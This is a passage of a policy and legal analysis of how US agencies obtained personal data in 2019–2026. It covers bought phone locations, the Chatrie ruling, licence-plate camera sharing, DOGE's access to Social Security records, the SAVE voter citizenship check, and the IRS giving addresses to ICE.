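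### Identity files and airline tickets

Other brokers sell records that identify people by name. LexisNexis compiles files of people's addresses, phone numbers, relatives, vehicles and court records. In 2021 ICE signed a contract with the company worth up to $22.1 million, and searched the files more than 1.2 million times in seven months. An officer who has traced a phone to a house can use these files to find out who lives there.

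The Airlines Reporting Corporation, which several airlines own, processes ticket sales made through travel agents. It also sold federal agencies access to about five billion ticket records, which they could search by passenger name or credit card. In its contract, the company asked Customs and Border Protection not to reveal where the data came from. After journalists exposed the arrangement in 2025 and members of Congress objected, the company said it would shut down the programme by the end of that year.

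### From bank records to *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search for evidence of a crime. In the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. This third-party doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), about cheques and deposit slips at a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled phone numbers. Police could obtain such records without a warrant.

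The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they revealed far more than bank records did, and that people do not really choose to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

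The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids phone and internet companies to sell sensitive customer data to government agencies, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026). Modern data brokers barely existed at the time, and the Act does not mention them. A company that may not sell its data to the FBI can therefore sell it to a broker, which can sell it to the FBI. Sobel concluded in *End-Running Warrants* (2023) that these purchases broke no existing statute. The federal rules on computer matching don't cover them either.

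The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Witnesses saw the robber apparently talking on a phone, so police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to say whose phones were in a given area. Google first supplied data, without names, on 19 users who were within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Officers picked nine of them, and Google sent two hours of location data for each, including movements outside the area. Officers then picked three, and Google gave their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

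On 29 June 2026 the Court held that police had carried out a search when they acquired his location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the right question was whether the records were Chatrie's property. The government had made two main arguments:

- **Two hours is too short to reveal much.** Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that officers who can choose any two hours from a complete record have access to all of it.
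- **Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History.** Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to do so and told some of them that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise. People do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Samuel Alito, in the main dissent, objected that the data covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had opted in. He also predicted that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) calls this outcome almost certain.

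The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and therefore whether police can write a lawful geofence warrant at all. In a footnote, the Court said its decision does not call into doubt a geofence search without a warrant when urgent circumstances make one reasonable. After a bombing, police would probably rely on that footnote, and a judge would consider their reasons only afterwards.

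Google had already limited such searches by moving Location History from its own servers to users' phones in July 2025. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Like the Apple–Google tracing system, this change works without an official's cooperation, but it covers only Google's records, and many other apps still collect locations.

### Does the ruling reach purchases?

No court appears to have decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location data. The DIA told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring one. According to a January 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies treat such data as publicly available because anyone can buy it. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at the March hearing that if others can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to find a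 child molester or a cartel leader. He compared it to rubbish left at the kerb, which police may search without a warrant.

This argument has some force. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies that collect or sell data. Companies sell data voluntarily, whereas Google had to obey a warrant. It would also be odd if a foreign government could buy records that the FBI could not. A letter from Senator Wyden's office describes a contractor who used such data to follow phones from American special-operations bases to a disused cement factory in Syria.

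The comparison with rubbish is weak, though, because someone who throws away a letter knows what they are discarding, while few users of a weather app know that a broker will have their movements. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that such users have shared their data even less willingly than Chatrie had, and that it makes little sense for them to lose their rights because an agency paid for the data. Foreign spies can also buy the same records, which is a better reason to stop the sale than to let more agencies buy them.

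*Chatrie* weakens the agencies' arguments about consent and short periods. On purchases, its wording can support either side. Kagan wrote at one point that police intrude when they "demand" location records, which describes a warrant better than a sale, but elsewhere that they intrude when they "access" the records, which would cover both. One of her reasons, that Location History is like a personal journal that users consult themselves, fits broker data poorly because people don't use brokers' files that way. But users didn't consult the mast records in *Carpenter* either, and the Court protected those.

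The government's best remaining argument is therefore that buying data is different from compelling its disclosure. I think the reasoning favours requiring a warrant, but a court may not get the chance to rule soon.

Defendants seldom learn that bought data was used in their case. Published terms for Locate X forbid customers from citing its data in court documents or using it to support a warrant. When the Texas Observer contacted 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, none could give an example of Tangles appearing in court records. Even a case that did come to light could take years to resolve, as the ruling in *Chatrie* came seven years after police obtained the warrant.

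### Bills and state laws

Congress could settle the question faster. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require agencies to get a court order before obtaining this kind of data from brokers. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. In March 2026 members of both parties introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would also restrict such purchases. Supporters tried to attach these limits to the renewal of section 702, the foreign-surveillance law that lapsed in June. By July Congress had enacted none of them.

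In 2025, Montana became the first state to close the gap for its own police. Other states have restricted the supply of data. Maryland and Oregon now ban companies from selling people's precise locations, and California lets residents use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data. Limits on supply may be more useful than limits on police, because they also reduce what federal agencies and foreign governments can buy. But they depend on brokers knowing and admitting where their data came from.

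The Federal Trade Commission also acted against Gravy Analytics and Venntel in December 2024. Its complaint described how a group had bought phone data to track priests, one of whom had to resign. The resulting order restricts the sale of data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

### Licence-plate cameras and the sharing setting

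A licence-plate camera photographs each passing car and records its plate number, the place and the time. The state's vehicle register links that number to the owner's name.

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the largest network of licence-plate cameras for American police. Each police department formally controls its own records and can open them to no one else, to particular departments, to the whole state, or to every participating department in the country. The national option is reciprocal, so a department that wants to search other towns' cameras must open its own. An officer can then search thousands of local holdings with one query. In May 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, and gave her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family had feared for her safety.

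The case for sharing camera data is that a stolen car or a kidnapper can leave a town in minutes, and a department that sees only its own cameras will lose the trail. But a town that shares data for this purpose has little control over why officers elsewhere search it. Those officers type in a reason, which can be as vague as "investigation".

ICE made use of this without its own Flock contract. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on search logs from Danville, Illinois, which showed more than 4,000 searches by local and state police for federal agencies or for reasons that appeared to concern immigration. Illinois has banned the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement since January 2024. In August 2025 a state audit found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, and the company paused its trial programmes with federal agencies. In October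 researchers at the University of Washington reported that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol.

Several cities withdrew from licence-plate camera programmes. Austin let its programme end in June 2025, and the Chicago suburbs of Evanston and Oak Park voted or moved to end their contracts that August. In California, Santa Cruz followed in January 2026, and Mountain View switched off its cameras in February after police found that outside agencies had been able to search the data without the city's permission. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 makes police delete plate records after 21 days and restricts sharing outside the state. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025.

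A city that leaves the network protects the plate records from its own streets, but other towns' cameras still record its residents when they drive past. ICE can also buy plate records. In 2018 it began paying for access to a commercial database that draws partly on cameras mounted on repossession agents' cars.

The Constitution may protect drivers less than phone users. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court distinguished phone tracking from a 1983 case in which police followed a car with a radio beeper. It stressed that the beeper showed only movements on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' surgeries. Police can argue that plate cameras also record only movements on public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose reply that it would be illogical to protect people inside a church or a clinic while letting the government record everyone who arrives and leaves.

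### Dates for a purchase and a setting

The table follows ICE's purchases of phone locations and federal access to Flock cameras in Illinois.

| Date | ICE's phone-location purchases | Flock cameras in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No single event | January 2025: the new administration expands deportations |
| Legal authority | No new law or court order | None; state law forbade immigration use |
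| Access | 2019: first known purchases | By August 2025: border agency's trial access |
| Linkage | Varied by case | None needed beyond the plate number |
| First use | By February 2020: tracking immigrants | Not public |
| First effective check | Late 2023: ICE stops using the data | August 2025: Flock pauses federal trials |

How quickly the law can change hardly matters in either case, because nobody waited for a new law. ICE used the phone data for more than three years, stopped, and was buying again less than two years later. The inspector general's criticism had led to a change of practice but left ICE able to sign another contract.

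## Social Security records, voter rolls and the SAVE citizenship check, 2025 to 2026

A president can order one federal agency to open its records to another, whereas ICE had to find a seller and sign a contract before it could search phone locations. President Trump signed two such orders within a week in March 2025. Executive Order 14243 told agencies to remove "information silos". Executive Order 14248, on elections, led within 58 days to a system that checks voters' citizenship against Social Security records.

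### DOGE at the Social Security Administration

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order required agency heads to give its staff "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems. Within weeks, DOGE teams were working inside the Treasury, the Education Department, the government's personnel office and the Social Security Administration (SSA). The Privacy Act still applied, so the government relied on its exception for agency employees who need a record for their work. It gave DOGE members posts inside each agency and argued that they needed nearly all the records to look for fraud.

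The order on silos followed on 20 March. It gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or change any guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified data, and it sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so statutory firewalls stayed in place. But it removed the agencies' own rules, and officials who might have refused a request now knew that the president wanted them to agree.

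That same day Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred the DOGE team from Social Security records that identified people, in a case brought by unions and a retirees' group. Hollander called the team's work a "fishing expedition" for fraud, based on little more than suspicion. She also ordered DOGE to delete the data it had already acquired, as LAist reported, but later let team members see records if they completed background checks, training and paperwork. The Supreme Court lifted her restrictions six to three on 6 June 2025, according to Totenberg (2025), and sent the case back to the appeals court. In April 2026 that court vacated her order without deciding whether the access had been lawful.

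In August 2025 Charles Borges, the SSA's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied the Numident, the master file of everyone with a Social Security number, to a cloud server without independent security controls. The SSA replied that the data was in a secure environment and that it knew of no breach. Borges had warned of a serious risk but had not alleged that outsiders had taken the file.

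On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected several statements it had made to Hollander. It admitted that in March 2025 DOGE members had shared data through an outside company's server that the SSA had not approved. The SSA could not say exactly what data they had put on the server or whether it was still there. A team member had also sent a DOGE adviser an encrypted file that the SSA believed held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Another team member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The SSA had seen no evidence that the group received any data.

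These admissions weaken the appeals court's suggestion that a later deletion order might remedy any harm, because the SSA had already said it did not know where some of the data was.

Journalists and members of Congress had by then alleged that DOGE was combining records on a much larger scale. In April 2025 Gerald Connolly, the leading Democrat on the House oversight committee, cited whistleblowers who said DOGE was building a "master database" from Social Security, tax and health records. No court or official has confirmed that DOGE finished such a database. DOGE staff are confirmed to have had very wide access to records, lost track of some copies and at least discussed using the records to look for illegal voters. The clearest confirmed case of consolidation is SAVE, which the government announced.

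### What changed in May 2025

In 1986, Congress ordered the creation of SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005. SAVE originally required officials to enter an immigration number, such as the one on a green card. State election offices often don't have these numbers, and people born in the United States normally don't have one.

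Five states, led by Florida and Texas in separate suits, went to court in 2024 and 2025 because they could not get answers to most of their questions from the old system. The election order of 25 March 2025 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give states a free way to verify the citizenship of registered voters, and the SSA to make its databases available.

DHS and the SSA signed a letter agreement on 15 May and launched the new version of SAVE seven days later, according to the federal judge who heard the challenge to it (Sooknanan, 2026, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*).

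| | Before May 2025 | From May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mainly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Almost anyone with a Social Security number |
| Search by | Immigration number | Immigration number, or full or partial Social Security number |
| Requests | One person at a time | Whole lists |
| Volume | 24.7 million in fiscal year 2024 | More than a million a day |

On average, the updated system handled about 15 times more requests a day than before the update. The older volume comes from the government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026). The newer one comes from *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* by Sauer (2026), the government's top advocate at the Supreme Court.

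The agencies published no Privacy Act notice before the launch. DHS's privacy staff recorded in July and September 2025 that the new system was "not in compliance" with the Act. DHS published its notice on 31 October, 162 days after the launch, and the SSA followed on 12 November. Both notices invited comments on a system that was already running, so the agencies did not meet even the Act's weak requirement of 30 days for comment beforehand.

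### One voter's query

Suppose a woman moves from Peru to Louisiana on a work visa in 2009 and gets a Social Security number. She becomes a citizen in 2019 and registers to vote, but doesn't tell the SSA, since the law doesn't require her to. In 2026 a state election official checks the voter roll.

1. The official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date and Social Security number, or just its last four digits, and uploads it to SAVE.
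2. SAVE sends the woman's details to the SSA, which compares them with the Numident. The SSA tells DHS whether the number, name and birth date each match. It adds her country of birth, whether she is dead, and a one-letter citizenship code. If the state supplied only four digits of her number, the SSA gives DHS all nine.
3. Her code is B, which means "legal alien, eligible to work". It was right in 2009.
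4. If her Social Security record or the state's file includes an immigration number, SAVE automatically searches 16 more federal systems. If these don't settle the matter, an analyst looks by hand. One of these searches will probably find her naturalisation.
5. If neither file has an immigration number, the automated search stops. The state sees a message asking for one. It probably doesn't have it, so it must ask her to prove that she is a citizen.

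If she has moved or misses the letter, she could lose her registration. A neighbour born in New Orleans would normally have code A and pass at step 3 without hearing about the check.

The extra searches at step 4 are a safeguard because they use records other than the outdated one. But they depend on a number that people with the oldest Social Security records may not have on file, so the errors fall mostly on naturalised citizens.

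SAVE is mainly a federated search, in which the SSA keeps its file and DHS queries it. Sooknanan nevertheless called the system a "centralized federal database", with good reason. DHS creates a case for each person checked and keeps it for ten years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). After tens of millions of queries, DHS has its own large collection of records on people who never applied to it for anything.

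### How many voters were wrongly flagged?

By September 2026 the new system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Even if every flag were right, noncitizens would make up about one in 2,270 of the voters checked.

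Many of the flags could be wrong, as in any search for a rare trait. If one citizen in 2,270 had records that were out of date in a way that SAVE's later searches missed, those errors alone would account for all 28,635 flags. Nobody has published a national count of how many of the people flagged are citizens. The total also doesn't show how many other voters had to find their papers because a search was inconclusive.

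The best evidence of errors comes from Texas. In October 2025 the state announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of its more than 18 million voters. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had shown proof of citizenship when they registered. The list is too small to give a national error rate, but it shows that the state could have removed some mistakes by checking its own files first. Some members of the League of Women Voters in Texas had to prove their citizenship, and the state cancelled the registrations of others. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026) describes a newly naturalised woman who lost her registration without knowing it.

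The agencies had expected this. DHS warned in internal papers that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could produce false results. The SSA cautioned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but might not be current for other uses. It had little reason to record when a worker became a citizen, since the change need not affect a pension. Such gaps are a practical argument for purpose limitation, apart from privacy. One voter in Virginia tried to correct the SSA's record before the November 2025 election and failed.

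Sauer argued for the government that SAVE disqualifies nobody. He said it only reports whether federal records confirm citizenship, leaving states to decide what to do, and never definitively asserts that someone is not a citizen. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Sooknanan's account that SAVE can return "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status only noncitizens hold. A state that pays staff to run its whole voter roll through SAVE also presumably intends to act on the results.

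### A judgment that lasted 95 days

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the privacy group EPIC sued on 30 September 2025. On 17 November Judge Sooknanan refused to halt the system because the challengers had not yet shown that it would do them irreparable harm. States kept checking their rolls, and the challengers could prove harm only after some of the League's members had lost their registrations.

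Sooknanan ruled against the government on 22 June 2026 and set the new system aside. She relied on three laws:

- The Social Security Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if the government obtains or maintains them under a law passed since October 1990.
- The Privacy Act limits disclosures between agencies and requires notice before a new use. When she refused to pause her judgment on 8 July, Sooknanan wrote that letting agencies publish afterwards would "eviscerate" that requirement.
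- The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary, including disclosures that they could seldom stop under the Privacy Act alone.

She also pointed to the 1988 law on computer matching, which says that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" that combines or links records from other agencies' systems. The clause doesn't itself ban such a data bank, but it shows that Congress had considered the idea and did not want to approve it by accident.

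The government switched the new functions off, but two weeks later a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. DHS had settled those states' lawsuit in November 2025, while the League's suit was pending, by promising to keep both bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number. The settlement gave the states a claim to the system regardless of whether the system was lawful, and the judge enforced the settlement without ruling on that question.

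On 4 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused by two votes to one to pause Sooknanan's judgment. The government argued that the 1990 confidentiality rule did not cover Social Security numbers because the SSA had collected them since the 1930s, and that SAVE discloses no number because it tells a state only whether someone is a citizen. The court held that the government had raised both arguments too late. It also found them unconvincing, because the SSA updates its records under newer laws and gives DHS a full Social Security number whenever a state supplies four digits that match.

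### What "notwithstanding" covers

The government applied to the Supreme Court on 8 September and won 17 days later. The ruling, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), rests mainly on section 1373 of Title 8 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1996. The section's first two subsections begin "Notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law" and bar officials and agencies from restricting the exchange of information about immigration status with DHS. The first also mentions citizenship. The third subsection requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's status.

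The majority reasoned that if nobody may restrict this exchange, Congress must have authorised DHS to request and receive the information. Otherwise an SSA official would have to break one law or the other. The majority concluded that section 1373 "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure elsewhere in the Code". It also saw the duty to answer states as a sign that Congress had a system like the new SAVE in mind.

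Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, answered in dissent that section 1373 restrains officials and agencies, not statutes. When Congress makes a record confidential, she reasoned, the restriction comes from a statute, and section 1373 doesn't mention statutory restrictions. The majority called this distinction "illusory" because a law works only when an official invokes it to refuse a request.

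Both readings are plausible. The majority's gives more force to the words "any other provision of Federal … law". On Jackson's reading, those words would override only laws that let an official choose to withhold something. But her reading fits the list of who may not restrict information sharing, and it suits the problem Congress faced in 1996, when some cities were telling their staff not to report immigrants to the federal government. The D.C. Circuit had also made a strong argument for her reading. In the same 1996 act, Congress set up a system for checking whether new employees could legally work, and it expressly told the SSA to match names and numbers, specified what the SSA could send back and limited how others could use it. Section 1373 has none of that detail. It would be odd for Congress to write careful rules for checking one new employee but permit checks on every voter in a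 state without mentioning Social Security.

The majority's reading could matter well beyond voting, although it covers only information about citizenship or immigration status exchanged with DHS. But the majority also let the SSA keep sending DHS full Social Security numbers as part of the check. The majority did not say whether the same clause would override the stricter secrecy rules for census forms or tax returns, which immigration officials have sought under other provisions. An agency that wanted those records would now have a better argument than it had before September.

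The justices also disagreed about who would suffer more while the case continued. The majority said that Sooknanan's order kept the government from helping states before the midterm elections. Jackson replied that the majority had considered only the harm to the government, which she said was outweighed by the harm of burdening "even a few lawful voters" (Stella, 2026, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*).

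### A forecast with immediate effects

A stay rests on predictions and is not a final ruling. The government had to show a reasonable chance that the Supreme Court would take the case, a fair prospect that it would win, and a likelihood of irreparable harm in the meantime. The majority's opinion uses the word "likely" repeatedly. The D.C. Circuit had already expedited the appeal, in which the judges can consider arguments the government raised too late. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) accurately called the result a temporary win.

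The Supreme Court majority did accept that the challengers probably had the right to sue, because a naturalised voter in Louisiana would have to take steps to prove her citizenship. Sauer had argued that only the states could cause such an injury. If the majority's prediction about the right to sue holds, people whom a linked system is likely to misidentify can challenge it before they lose anything.

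For voters, however, a forecast can have the same effect as a ruling. The stay came 39 days before the election on 3 November. Federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election, so Jackson expected states to use SAVE before then only to check individual voters, if at all. The administration and some Republican officials say that the 90-day rule doesn't protect noncitizens who should never have been on the rolls. Whichever side is right, the 90-day period ended on election day, and states can now use the system for large-scale removals until the next one begins, even though the courts may later find the system unlawful.

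NPR reported that the stay also lets the administration use SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. A later executive order would have used citizenship lists from DHS to control who could vote by post. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026) reports that the Court let that order proceed in one case in August, while a nationwide injunction remained in another. In September the Court blocked the order, according to Talking Points Memo. Within about 16 months of its launch, a tool for answering states' questions about their own voters had become part of a plan for a federal list of all adult citizens.

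### The states' voter rolls

The federal government has no voter roll of its own. Each state keeps one or has its counties do so, and a president can't order a state official to hand it over the way he can order the SSA to share its records.

From May 2025 the Justice Department asked most states for their full voter lists, which contain more than the public versions that campaigns can usually get. The full lists include birth dates, driving-licence numbers and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, the details needed to link a voter to other records. Some states sent everything, some sent the public version, and others refused. The department sued Maine and Oregon in September 2025, and by early 2026 it had sued more than 20 states. DHS confirmed in September 2025 that the Justice Department was sharing voter data with it.

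The Justice Department relied mainly on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which lets the attorney general inspect election records after stating the basis and purpose of the demand. Congress wrote the law to help federal lawyers prove that officials were keeping Black citizens from registering. The department said it needed the voter lists to check that states were maintaining them properly.

The first judges to rule on the merits rejected this. Judge David Carter dismissed the suit against California, *United States v. Weber*, on 15 January 2026. He did not accept the department's stated purpose, and he warned that a central collection of voter data would discourage people from registering. He wrote that the sponsors of the Privacy Act wanted to make it "legally impossible" for the government to assemble a dossier like those in *1984*, an account that Sooknanan later quoted. Judges in Oregon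 and Michigan dismissed similar suits in February. The Michigan judge, a Trump appointee, held that the 1960 law covers papers that election officials receive, such as registration forms, but not a list that the state creates itself. The department appealed.

These rulings differ from the SAVE litigation because the states still had their records, so no records moved while the judges considered the law. At the SSA, DOGE already had the data, and the courts had to decide whether to take it away. When records are held separately, the government that wants them has to wait while the courts decide, which probably protects the records more than any single clause of the Privacy Act.

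It has two weaknesses, though. The first is that states can choose to share their own files. While the Justice Department was losing in court, 26 states sent SAVE the details of 65 million voters, many of them willingly because they wanted the results. California's refusal therefore did little to protect a voter in Texas. The second is that criminal investigators can seize records with a warrant. On 28 January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant seized ballots and other records of the 2020 election from Fulton County, Georgia. When the FBI came for census forms in Colorado Springs in 1980, a federal confidentiality law gave the staff grounds to refuse, but county election officials had no equivalent. A warrant also needs only one judge's approval, usually given before the other side has been heard.

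The six dates for the three cases are as follows.

| Date | DOGE at the SSA | SAVE | Justice Department's demands for voter rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 20 January 2025: Trump creates DOGE | 25 March 2025: election order | 25 March 2025: election order |
| Legal authority | Disputed: Privacy Act exception for staff who need records | 15 May 2025: letter agreement, later defended under section 1373 | Disputed: Civil Rights Act of 1960 |
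| Access | February 2025 | 22 May 2025: launch | 2025, in states that complied |
| Linkage | Not established | From 22 May 2025, at each query | Not public |
| First use | None confirmed | By autumn 2025: flagged voters must prove citizenship | Not public |
| First effective check | 20 March 2025: restraining order, lifted on 6 June | 22 June 2026: judgment, suspended on 25 September | 15 January 2026: California suit dismissed |

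DHS and the SSA took 58 days from the election order to build and launch the new SAVE. Sooknanan's judgment came 396 days after the launch and stopped the system for 95 days, or less in the four states with a settlement. The agencies could build SAVE quickly largely because they answered to the same president and could do most of the matching by Social Security number. The only pressure to hurry came from an executive order and an election more than a year away, not from a war or attack.

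## Tax and Medicaid addresses passed to immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) answers to the same president as the Social Security Administration, but a much stricter law protects its records. On 18 February 2025 the immigration agency ICE asked the IRS to help it find people to deport. IRS officials turned down that request and two more, and ICE received its first 47,289 addresses 170 days after the first request. Officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had less than an hour to hand over their data.

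### The law Congress wrote after Watergate

Before 1976 the executive branch decided who could see tax records. President Nixon had used them against his opponents, so after Watergate Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code to take that decision away from the president. *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes a Senate committee's view that tax information deserved essentially the same privacy as papers kept at home.

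Section 6103 makes tax returns and "return information" confidential unless a specific exception applies. Return information covers nearly everything the IRS holds about a person's taxes, including income, debts, name, mailing address and taxpayer number. Officials at other agencies who lawfully receive tax records may not pass them on freely either.

The exceptions for ordinary crimes depend on where the IRS got the information. If it came from the taxpayer, investigators need a judge's order, and the judge must have reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime. If the IRS created the information or got it from someone else, a written request is enough under paragraph (i)(2). Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, set out the conditions for a federal appeals court:

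- **Who asks.** The request must come from the head of a federal agency, its inspector general or certain Justice Department officials.
- **Who receives.** The IRS may give the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a non-tax criminal investigation, a grand jury inquiry or preparation for a court or administrative proceeding.
- **What for.** Those officials may use it solely for that work.
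- **What the request contains.** It must state the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years concerned, the criminal law involved and the specific reason why the information may be relevant.

Under (i)(2), investigators do not need a judge's order for a taxpayer's address, even though it normally comes from the taxpayer and other information from the taxpayer requires one. The provision does not count a taxpayer's identity as information from the taxpayer, and the tax code defines identity to include a mailing address.

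### Three refusals and an agreement

In February 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses and Social Security numbers of about 700,000 people with final deportation orders, along with information about their relatives and internet data. At the time, the IRS manual required staff to reject any request for addresses alone, because the requester was supposed to have an address already.

On 7 April the two agencies signed an agreement. ICE promised that each request would meet the conditions in (i)(2), and the IRS promised to send back any that did not. The agreement named one crime in particular, wilfully failing to leave the country within 90 days of a final deportation order. ICE had to cite a crime because the exception doesn't cover civil matters such as deportation. Several IRS officials resigned over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data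 Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). Ten days after the signing, the IRS deleted its rule against address-only requests.

*Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026) recounts that ICE then asked for much more. On 5 June, ICE sought the addresses of 7,615,279 people, its "full alien population", saying its main aim was to "enrich the data". The IRS refused within two days. It also found a request for about 7.3 million records deficient, because ICE had not supplied a letter from its head, a specific reason, enough detail about the investigators or a promise to use the addresses only for criminal cases.

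On 27 June ICE submitted a third version of its request, covering about 1.28 million people. The IRS official in charge of the legal review had told staff to send nothing until he approved it. Treasury officials told them to ask a different official, who approved the request the same day. The third request was more complete than the earlier ones, but the change of reviewer probably also mattered, since courts later found that the request still broke the law in several ways. The IRS sent the addresses on 7 August.

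### "Don't Care 12345"

Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS found the addresses. ICE supplied a file with spaces for each person's name, taxpayer number and address. The IRS left out people who had not overstayed a deportation order by more than 90 days. For most of the others, it worked as follows:

1. Software checked that the address space contained a number of five or nine digits, the length of an American postcode.
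2. It looked for a tax record with the same first name, last name and Social Security number.
3. If it found one, the IRS released the last address on that record without comparing it with the address ICE had supplied.

This method produced 42,695 of the 47,289 addresses, or 90.3 percent. The rest came from a second matching method.

On 11 February 2026 the IRS's chief risk officer, Dottie Romo, told the courts that some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address" and some had no street name or number. She estimated that such entries affected fewer than 5 percent of the people whose addresses the IRS had released. Shaw reports in *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* that the government called this an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy.

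Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal court in Washington thought the problem was much more serious. She wrote on 26 February that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" or "00000" as an address and still received the real one. Nobody is known to have typed either, but the software would have accepted both. Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* reports that an appeals court added in September that the digits did not have to be a real postcode. Romo's 5 percent counts only the visibly bad entries, but the judges' objection applies to all 42,695 because the IRS had not checked whether any of ICE's addresses belonged to the taxpayer.

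The method probably matched records quite accurately, provided that ICE had the right Social Security numbers. But the address requirement in section 6103 also serves to make it harder to ask about a million people at once, because an investigator must already know something about each person.

### Why the rulings fit together

The courts' decisions look contradictory until one separates the questions they answered.

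| Date | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Kollar-Kotelly, Washington | Could the IRS continue sharing as it had in August? | No |
| 5 February 2026 | Talwani, Massachusetts | Could ICE use the addresses it already had? | No |
| 24 February 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Did the agreement, as written, break the law? | Probably not |
| 8 September 2026 | The same appeals court | Did the IRS's actual procedure break the law? | Probably |

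The government won in February on the words of the statute. If an address does not count as information from the taxpayer, the IRS can release it without a judge's order. The government also stresses the word "shall", which makes disclosure compulsory once a valid request arrives. An agency must supply the taxpayer's address to make a request, but the government points out that the statute doesn't require a current one, so an agency can send an old address and get the new one back. The government also cites a 1981 Senate report that described (i)(2) as a way to get the current addresses of men who had broken the law on registering for military service.

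The challengers replied that Congress had added the clause about identity only so that the IRS could identify the taxpayer when it sent investigators other information, such as a bank document. A 1982 report by members of both houses supports this reading, and so did the IRS's manual until April 2025. The challengers also relied on the separate exception for finding fugitives, which requires a judge's order.

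Edwards answered that the text was clear enough to outweigh all of this, and that the fugitive exception lets the IRS release far more than addresses. I think the court read the text correctly, but its reading gives investigators who want only an address little reason to go to a judge.

Even so, the February ruling covered only valid requests. The government had assured the judges that the IRS would not answer a request without a proper address, but shortly before the ruling it had to admit that the IRS had answered such requests. Edwards noted the admission but left the issue for the other case, because the challengers had contested only the written agreement.

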